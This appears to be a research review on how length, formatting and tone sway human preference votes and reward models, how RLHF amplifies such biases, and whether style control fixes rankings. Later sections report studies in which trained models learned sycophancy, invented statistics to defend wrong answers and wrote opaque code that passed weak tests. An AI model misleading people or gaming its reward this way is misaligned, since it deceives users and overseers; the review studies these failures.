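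Length had by far the largest effect. Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text, headings or lists would win less than 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the figure for lists rose to about 53%. Much of voters' apparent preference for lists was therefore probably a preference for longer answers.

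After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

### What French voters preferred

*What Wins a Vote?* extended this method to 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, with 116 models in the main analysis. The researchers measured only the text that voters could see when they voted, and fitted two versions of style control. The formatting version controlled for bold text, headings, lists, emojis and code blocks. The full version added length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety.

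The results are changes in the odds of winning, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. When two models are equally strong, each has odds of 1. Raising one model's odds by 19%, to 1.19, increases its chance of winning only from 50% to 54.3% (1.19/2.19).

The table shows how much an answer gains on each feature from being one standard deviation ahead of its rival. The brackets give the chance that an answer with that lead wins when the two models are equally strong.

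| Feature | Formatting version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% (54.3%) | +11.0% (52.6%) |
| Headings | +9.1% (52.2%) | +6.8% (51.6%) |
| Lists | +6.6% (51.6%) | +1.7% (50.4%) |
| Emojis | +3.5% (50.9%) | +3.3% (50.8%) |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (50.2%) | +2.4% (50.6%) |
| Length | Not included | +8.3% (52.0%) |
| Vocabulary variety | Not included | +16.8% (53.9%) |

The figures for code blocks in the formatting version and lists in the full version could easily be due to chance.

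Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words within each run of 50 words. It was almost unrelated to length, so it isn't just another sign of a long answer. It may partly reflect how specific an answer is, because an answer full of technical terms repeats itself less.

The individual figures are less certain than they look, because long answers tend to have more of every kind of formatting. Adding length and language to the calculation cut the figure for bold text by almost half on the same set of votes, from 20.4% to 11.0%. Leaving out the models' strengths raised it to 29.1%. More than half of that larger association therefore came from differences between models, since models that use more bold text also tend to win more.

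Bold text mattered more than length on the French site, the reverse of what LMSYS found. This may be partly because the researchers measured length as the plain difference in tokens, which treats 200 extra tokens the same whether the answers are short or long. Length mattered much more between short answers. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of being preferred by 44.6% for short answers and 6.3% for long ones. The typical answer had 691 tokens, and many voters may already have had all the detail they wanted.

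Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. In the formatting version, it raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after a single question, but by only 7.4% when they voted after two or more. Between equal models, those increases mean a 56.5% and a 51.8% chance of winning. In the full version, the increase fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the figure for vocabulary variety hardly changed.

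Perhaps voters rely on visible structure until they have seen how well a model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But only 11% of the votes came from longer conversations, and voters chose whether to continue, so those who asked follow-up questions may have cared less about bold text from the start.

The association with bold text was strongest for some subjects where errors can do serious harm. It was 64% for politics, 44% for law and 36% for health, compared with 15% for education. Some of these groups were small, so their order is uncertain. The estimate for translations was negative, but this could be chance. A negative estimate is what one might expect there, since bold text serves little purpose in translations.

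These small advantages made a large difference to the rankings. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places.

### Other sites and other kinds of style

Voters on an American platform also preferred longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally shows users two answers in the middle of a conversation. Answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, but only 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Two thousand tokens is almost three times the length of a typical answer on the French site, and the win rates aren't adjusted for which models wrote the longer answers.

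Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, possibly because they associated the wait with careful thought. A ranking adjusted for style depends on which features its makers count as style, including whether they count loading time. OpenAI's o3, which often used little formatting, rose from 9th place to 5th when Scale AI adjusted only for formatting. It dropped from 9th to 11th when Scale AI adjusted only for loading time, and stayed 9th with all the adjustments together.

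The effect of tone is also hard to separate from how well an answer does the task. In votes that Arena analysed, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. The very negative answers probably did well because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them, which made the tone part of the task.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences without deciding in advance which features to measure. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that can find recurring patterns, on the differences between paired answers in seven preference datasets. A language model then described each pattern, and the researchers estimated how it affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

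Movva and colleagues found that in the Chatbot Arena data, answers with more headings, lists and bold text than their rival were 19 percentage points more likely to win. This is much larger than the French result of 19% higher odds. If the effect is symmetrical, the more formatted answer wins about 59.5% of the time. But the study measured these kinds of formatting together and did not adjust for which model wrote each answer. Some of the difference probably comes from stronger models using more formatting.

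That explanation doesn't work for the Community Alignment dataset, in which a single model wrote all the candidate answers. Using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points. Although lists did better on average, the researchers estimate that 18% of the people who judged these answers preferred paragraphs.

Other preferences reversed from one dataset to another. People tended to like an informal tone on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but dislike it in PRISM, where participants often discussed values and controversial subjects. They may want different things from a joke on Reddit and a discussion of abortion, so it is hard to call a preference for one tone a general bias.

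### Bias or better answers?

Style control may be removing a bias, or it may be removing useful evidence of quality.

The French votes are compatible with both views. Models that used more formatting had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. The formatting might have raised their ratings, or their developers might have made them better at both substance and presentation. Heavily formatted models fell in the adjusted ranking, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because style control lowers their ratings by design.

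*What Wins a Vote?* therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on people's preferences. If style control removes only bias, the adjusted ranking should usually match the benchmarks better than the raw one, but it didn't. The broadest comparison covered 38 models and used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. For GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the figures were 0.753, 0.741 and 0.664.

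The ranking adjusted for formatting had a lower correlation than the raw ranking with all seven benchmarks, and the fully adjusted ranking had a lower correlation with six. The same models appear in several comparisons, so the seven results are not independent, and some comparisons include only ten models. All the differences between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings could be due to chance. For the Epoch index, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in correlation of 0.079 to a rise of 0.054.

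The comparison also leaves out some of the most important models, including GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which had no matching scores in the Epoch index. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be better than Mistral Medium will find the adjusted ranking more plausible, but that expectation is not independent evidence that the ranking is more accurate.

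Even if the raw ranking clearly proved more accurate than one adjusted for formatting, this would not show that formatting makes an answer better. A well-funded developer may build a more capable model and also train it to write attractive answers. Formatting would then be a sign of a capable model, and adjusting for it would make the ranking less accurate. A voter comparing two answers could still be swayed by bold text that made neither more correct.

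In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers, so differences in developers' skill can't explain why people preferred lists. But the answers differed in content as well as layout, and the same people preferred practical steps to general advice about attitude. Practical steps often come as a list, so they may have chosen those answers more for the steps than for the bullet points.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A heading can improve an answer by helping readers find what they need, but it can also make a wrong answer more appealing. The size of each effect is unknown because, as the French researchers point out, measuring it would take an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content the same.

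### Doctors' preferences and safety ratings

Comparing experts' preferences with their separate safety ratings can show whether preference at least tracks what matters most in an answer. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, more than 730 clinicians made 26,804 choices between answers to clinical questions. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 for harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative score meant a clinically significant failure.

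The winning answers were longer, and long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (50% against 24%). But models may write more when cases are harder, and answers to long case descriptions also failed more often than answers to short ones.

The most preferred model, gpt-oss-120b, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. The second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked near the bottom, failed in 6.8%. Across the 12 models whose failure rates the paper lists, those rates have almost no rank correlation with preference (about 0.06). However, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, and presents it as a sign that the two are misaligned.

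The models did not all answer the same questions. Only some had to interpret heart traces, a task on which 87% of answers failed on accuracy. Comparisons between models therefore provide little evidence about whether doctors prefer unsafe answers.

Individual votes are more informative. In about 5,160 comparisons, the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both.

| | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
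|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 37% | 2% |

When clinicians rated one answer as safer than the other, they voted for it 93% of the time. As the paper emphasises, many votes carried no information about safety, but this was mostly because the clinician had rated the two answers as equally safe. A model trained on those votes would learn little about safety from them, and might learn to win them in other ways.

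The close agreement could also be misleading. Clinicians may rate an answer as safer because they like it (a halo effect). And an error they don't notice lowers neither their rating nor the chance that they vote for the answer, so this comparison can't reveal missed errors.

The paper's finding that "surface" features predicted votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness is even weaker. The surface features included length and clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. Completeness is partly a matter of substance, since a medical answer that omits a warning sign could lead to a death. The two sets of features also overlapped heavily, so we can't tell how much of the doctors' preference came from presentation alone.

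### What people say they value and what they reward

People who judge answers usually say they care about accuracy. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared such statements with the same people's ratings of answers. In the PRISM dataset they used, 1,396 people first rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, being "factual and informative" 89, and safety 80. The survey didn't ask about length or formatting.

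Participants then talked to chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings. They compared answers to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

Of the 12 features measured, length had the strongest association with an answer's score. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for an answer more closely related to the message and 1.9 for one with more lists and headings. Cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points), although people had said that safety was important. In later messages, where both answers came from the same model, the difference associated with length was smaller, at 1.8 points.

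The researchers checked whether people who gave a quality high priority also rewarded it more. They used a measurable feature of the text as a proxy for each quality, and found no detectable relationship on average. This doesn't establish that people don't know what they want, because some of these features were crude. For factuality, the researchers counted numbers and names, which can be as plentiful in a false answer as in a true one.

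When the researchers instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the models, people who valued a quality more did give higher ratings to models that scored well on it. Participants seem to have acted on their priorities, judging the qualities they valued as they perceived them in the answers.

Length may have influenced those perceptions. Participants rated longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. If raters take length as a sign of factual quality, telling them to give facts more weight won't necessarily reduce their preference for longer answers.

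Some of the preference for longer answers may have been reasonable. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, so a longer one often had room for useful information, and "factual and informative" covers both truth and detail. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later, which suggests that part of the preference for length was deliberate. Nobody checked whether the longer answers were more accurate.

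### How large is the effect?

Presentation has a modest influence on most individual votes. On the French site, an answer that was one standard deviation ahead in bold text had a 52.6% or 54.3% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, depending on the calculation. In the PRISM data, a lead of one standard deviation in length added 5.6 points, while the best and worst answers to a message were typically 52 points apart.

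Several small advantages in presentation can add up. In the full French calculation, an answer one standard deviation ahead in each of bold text, headings, length and vocabulary variety would have about 50% higher odds of winning, which gives it a 60% chance against an equally strong model. This may overstate the effect of presentation, because any of the four could also be a sign of a better answer.

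Rankings are more sensitive to presentation than votes are because close models differ by so little. On the usual rating scale, one standard deviation of bold text corresponds to 18 points in the full French calculation and 30 in the formatting version. On Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025, five models were within about 15 points of one another. A consistent advantage in bold text could have moved the lowest of the five above the highest, but it would have done little for a model 100 points behind.

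The number of errors voters missed is much harder to estimate. The French votes and the PRISM ratings have no answer key, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers before their analysis. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors barely lower overall scores, which suggests that voters could easily choose a better-presented answer over a more accurate one. The size of that risk depends on how strongly voters prefer correct answers when presentation is equal.

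Suppose voters choose a right answer over a wrong one 60% of the time when the two look alike. If the French associations are entirely due to presentation, that share would fall to 57% when the wrong answer is one standard deviation ahead on bold text alone, and to 50% when it is that far ahead on all four features. If voters instead choose the right answer 90% of the time when the two look alike, it would still win 86% of the votes against a wrong answer that far ahead on all four.

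## Does training on human preferences make errors harder to catch?

Training a chatbot on people's votes pushes it towards whatever earns more reward, so a style that wins only slightly more often can end up in most of its answers.

### How training amplifies a small preference

During RLHF, the developer also penalises the model for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model might learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. Let π₀(y) be the chance that the starting model gives answer y to a question, π(y) the chance after training, and r(y) the reward. The developer tries to maximise

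average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. The number β sets how strong the penalty is.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This is true only if r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

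On the French comparison site, answers with one standard deviation more bold text than their rivals had 19% higher odds of winning. If two answers have the same content but differ by this much in bold text, their difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model is the logarithm of those odds, ln 1.19, or 0.174. Dividing the formula for the bold answer by the formula for the plain one shows that training multiplies the odds of the model giving the bold answer rather than the plain one by exp(0.174/β).

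With β = 0.1, the odds of using the bold style rise 5.7-fold. A model that used it 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) would then use it 59% of the time (odds of 1.42).

| β | Odds of the bold style multiplied by | Share of answers in the bold style, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 23% |
| 0.12 | 4.3 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 59% |
| 0.04 | 77 | 95% |

These values of β are realistic. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) normally trained with 0.04 and used 0.12 for a stronger penalty.

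The calculation's assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. It treats bold text as the cause of the extra votes, although better answers may also contain more bold text. With the 11% figure from the full French calculation, the bold style would rise to 42% rather than 59%. It also assumes that the reward model reproduces voters' odds perfectly and that training reaches the optimum, but reward models learn from a limited number of votes and training only approximates the optimum.

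The scale of the rewards also affects the resulting chatbot. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different chatbots. A β of 0.1 leads to the figures above only if the developer leaves the rewards on the log-odds scale, and some developers rescale them.

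Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with exp(r(y)/β) among the starting model's answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) When the penalty is strong, a trait spreads if answers with it receive higher rewards on average. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can make a trait more common even though it lowers the average reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in raters' choices can pass through the reward model into the trained model's answers.

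Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Sycophancy concerns content rather than presentation, but the mathematics is the same. For each question, the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions.

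The researchers then had a second model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the chosen response more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

### From more polish to more missed errors

Amplifying a style can make errors harder to catch without making a model less accurate. If the starting model's polished answers are right as often as its plain ones, and polish raises the reward for right and wrong answers by the same amount, training on polish leaves the share of wrong answers unchanged but makes more of them polished. Suppose, as in the first worked example, that readers accept 40% of terse wrong answers and 60% of polished ones. If polished answers rise from 20% to 59% of the total, the false acceptance rate rises from 44% to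 52%.

Training could make errors harder to catch even if raters didn't care about polish. The formula also amplifies their preference for correct answers, but only where they can tell which answers are correct. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, 20% are obviously wrong and 20% are subtly wrong. Suppose also that raters choose a right answer over an obviously wrong one 60% of the time, but cannot tell a right answer from a subtly wrong one.

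With β = 0.1, training almost eliminates the obvious errors. Right answers rise to 75% and subtly wrong ones to 25%, because both earn the same reward. The model becomes more accurate, but people miss almost all of its remaining errors. A higher false acceptance rate after training therefore doesn't prove that style swayed the raters.

### Presentation biases in reward models

The derivation assumes that the reward model favours a style, and early reward models clearly favoured length. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and comparisons of conversational replies that a model had generated and labelled (RLCD). RLHF lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

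Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the higher reward came from length. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the new answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The gap between the two methods was just as small on the other datasets. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the length-trained model's answers averaged only 118 tokens on WebGPT, barely half the length of the ordinary RLHF answers.

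Raising the drift penalty from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, as expected from the formula. It made little difference on the other two datasets. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length, which left little room for change in either direction.

A newer study, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), tested the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while trying to keep the rest the same. In one jargon example, a sentence on how exercise helps to control blood pressure became a claim that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four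 reward models.

The reward models disagreed with the majority choice of three people in 39.4% of comparisons on average, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because three people are too few to show reliably what people in general prefer. But noise alone would not make the reward models lean consistently towards features that people slightly disliked.

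For lists, by contrast, the reward models' preference was close to people's. The models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and their choices differed from people's in only about 15% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. Human raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The reward models therefore seem to have copied the human preference for lists accurately but exaggerated a small imbalance towards jargon in the data. Any such exaggeration adds to the amplification in the derivation, which assumes a perfect reward model.

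Some of the latest reward models have the opposite bias about length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they generated a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would prefer both correct versions to the wrong answer equally often. An older reward model favoured the padded version, but several newer ones penalised it, sometimes so much that they preferred a shorter wrong answer. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected.

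All five reward models significantly preferred wrong answers that began "The answer is..." to wrong answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on such rewards will tend to state its wrong answers without hedging. This bias is the most worrying one for error detection, because crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed the most factual errors when the wording was assertive.

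Reward models also still favour longer, more formatted answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, collected pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which the voter had preferred the shorter, less formatted one. Four of the five reward models they tested agreed with the voter only 20% to 36% of the time, and the fifth agreed 51% of the time. These figures exaggerate the bias, because even a perfect model of the average voter would do badly on votes selected for going against the usual taste. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that reward models can favour, including bold text and exclamation marks.

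### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Unlike these studies, Wen and colleagues measured whether people miss more of a model's errors after it is trained with RLHF. They had people check the model's answers to reading questions and programming problems from before and after the training.

Each reading question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model, based on Llama 2 7B, chose an answer and argued for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

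For programming, a version of DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they built a simple substitute. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few easy tests, an average of 2.4 per program, so the substitute rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, about 34 on average. The substitute matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

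The evaluators were fairly skilled. The 35 who judged reading answers were native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 who judged programs were computer science and electronic engineering students who had used Python. During a training phase, the researchers removed people who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a reading answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. The outputs covered 250 questions of each type. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had written an output, and none of them saw the same question twice.

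On reading questions, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. On programs, a verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. Guessing on a program with full confidence would earn $5 on average, so the scheme encouraged people to commit to a verdict. However, the same payments applied to outputs from before and after training, so they can't easily explain the difference between the two.

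| Task and training reward | False acceptance rate, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

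After training, the models were barely more correct, but people approved their output more often and accepted many more of the wrong answers. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise in false acceptance.

Greater leniency can't explain all of it. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. Assuming that half of the reading answers and 35% of the programs were right both before and after training, sensitivity on the reading answers fell from about 0.4 to −0.4 with the task-specific reward model and from about 0.5 to 0.1 with the general one. On programs, it fell from about 0.9 to 0.3. These estimates are rough because the two sets of published rates cover different questions, but sensitivity clearly fell.

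The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Individual error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on programs, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The programming result has the weakest statistical support (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading result), as one would expect with only ten evaluators.

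### How the trained models misled people

Wen and colleagues read outputs and evaluators' comments to see what training had changed. On reading questions, both the starting and trained models invented evidence, but the trained models did it more convincingly. In one case, a trained model supported a wrong answer about the funding of academic journals with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained models also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer and argued for it consistently, whereas the starting model sometimes switched partway from defending one answer to defending the other.

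After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators struggled to understand the logic, so they relied on a few tests, and the wrong programs often passed them all. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first one. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

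Most of these changes are to content rather than presentation. An invented statistic is a false claim, and removing contradictions from an argument changes its content as well as its style. The layout of code is closer to presentation, but the trained model hid errors by making its code harder to read, the opposite of what processing fluency would predict. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can make errors harder to catch, but it provides little evidence about whether longer, better formatted or more confident answers are the reason.

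The improvement in the programs resembles the worked example with subtle errors. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests removes programs that fail easy tests and leaves those that fail only difficult ones. Evaluators who also write easy tests will then miss more of the failures, even if the model has not learned to persuade them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for choosing the correct answer or passing every test. On 160 of the original questions, these models became more accurate, and people's false acceptance rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On reading questions, the models' arguments were often unconvincing because they hadn't been rewarded for arguing well, and many evaluators chose "unsure". This supports the view that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

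### Flaws in the experiment

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that the method was not a standard RLHF pipeline. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, as a forum post in December 2025 and then on the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

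Their main objections concern the reading experiments. The reward models scored each argument without access to the passage, so they could not check whether it was true and could only reward it for sounding right. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the passages. The model answering the questions received only the opening of each passage, because the code cut its input to a few hundred tokens. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages, it classified between 86% and 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, training could only teach the model to argue persuasively for a guess.

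The programming experiment had a milder version of the issue. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each solution to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged the model to write dense code, which could explain why evaluators found it hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, the only setting they retested. Using the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. Their models also learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question. They then gave both the chatbot and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the chatbot reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

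They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their results don't support such a strong claim. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as it had in the original. Switching to a newer model, or asking it to reason first, must therefore explain part of the difference.

A more important gap is that the failed replication had no human evaluators. Its corrected model was wrong on 28% of the questions, and nobody measured how many of those errors people would have caught. As the example with subtle errors shows, a model can become much more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch. The replication is good evidence that ordinary RLHF would have improved the model's accuracy on this task, but not that the false acceptance rate would have stayed the same.

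Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. Real raters often lack the time to check a long source, so a reward model without the passage was meant to imitate weak human supervision. Wen and colleagues also said they had not instructed the models to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

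The reply reasonably defends studying flawed rewards, but it doesn't justify calling the setup standard. Even a hurried rater with the passage on the screen can look up a quotation, which these reward models never could. The paper also did not mention the missing text, so readers could not know how weak the supervision was. The shortened input handicapped the chatbot as well as its judge, and handicapping the chatbot has nothing to do with imitating human raters.

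The critique gives no reason to doubt that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models, even when they had the full passage. The reading experiments therefore show that people can be misled by a model that has learned to argue but had no way to learn which answers were correct. They don't show that normal RLHF produces such a model, and it would probably cause far smaller increases than the ones of about 24 percentage points in these experiments.

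The programming result is more robust, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward depended partly on whether the program worked. But it comes from the smallest group of evaluators. Its reward was also not a model of human preferences, so the result is better evidence about the danger of a weak test than about the danger of raters preferring polished answers.

### How much training still depends on human preferences

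Researchers in 2026 still describe human preferences as an ordinary part of training. Fein and colleagues write that RLHF "remains a popular method" for controlling how language models behave, and Liu and colleagues describe reward models as widely used. Neither paper estimates how much of a current model's training depends on these methods, so the share at the leading developers could be large or small. Both groups also study reward models, which gives them some reason to stress the importance of those models.

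The main alternative to training on human preferences is a checkable reward, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. Shapira and colleagues note that a bias in such a reward comes from a mistake in the check, not from human taste. If two answers make the same claims in different styles, a sound check gives both the same result. Neither style then earns more reward, so a style used 20% of the time stays at 20%.

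This protection covers only what the check measures. A checker that tests only the final number in a maths answer doesn't penalise a misleading explanation above it. Wen and colleagues also used a checkable reward, based on two easy tests, and people still missed more errors after the model had trained on it. Many questions, including most requests for advice, summaries and explanations, have no automatic check.

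A developer can replace human raters with a language model that judges answers, often by following written rules. Shapira and colleagues see this as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases, but model judges have biases of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The models also differed substantially from people in how they judged length and vagueness. All three models are now old, and newer judges may do better, but using a model as a judge doesn't guarantee that style won't affect the ratings.

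Human preferences can also enter training indirectly. Fein and colleagues point out that developers use reward models to filter training data and to select the best of several outputs. A model trained on checkable rewards for maths and code could therefore still pick up raters' taste in presentation from examples that a reward model selected for its earlier training.

Feedback from ordinary users may be a greater risk than ratings from paid workers. Users seldom have an answer key or a bonus for finding mistakes, so their approval depends even more on what they happen to notice. Chandna and colleagues criticise the experiment, but they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

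## Can presentation bias be removed after the ratings are collected?

A developer who finds that raters favoured long or heavily formatted answers can try to correct for this instead of paying for new ratings. The developer can change how votes are converted into scores, how a reward model learns from the votes, or how the chatbot trains on them. These methods can reduce the influence of style, but the developer can't use them to identify the false claims that raters missed.

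### Scoring answers as if they were equally long

In AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, the language model GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's and picks the winner of each comparison. The original score, the share of comparisons the chatbot won, was easy to inflate. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of its comparisons when Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

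Their correction, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, works much like style control for human votes. They fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(chatbot wins) = σ(difference in strength + φ × length difference + effect of the instruction)

The researchers scale the length difference so that very large gaps count little more than large ones. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The researchers then set the length term to zero and average the predicted chance of winning over all instructions. This estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

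The correction narrowed GPT-4's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The Arena votes were not adjusted for length, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's ratings favored long answers more than human votes did. The closer match doesn't show that the corrected score tracks accuracy.

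A developer can still game the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did well and were about as long as the baseline's. The raw score was 3.7%, but the formula treated the losses as an effect of short length and raised the score to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect lowered it to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected score varied between 23% and 29% when the model was simply asked for answers of different lengths.

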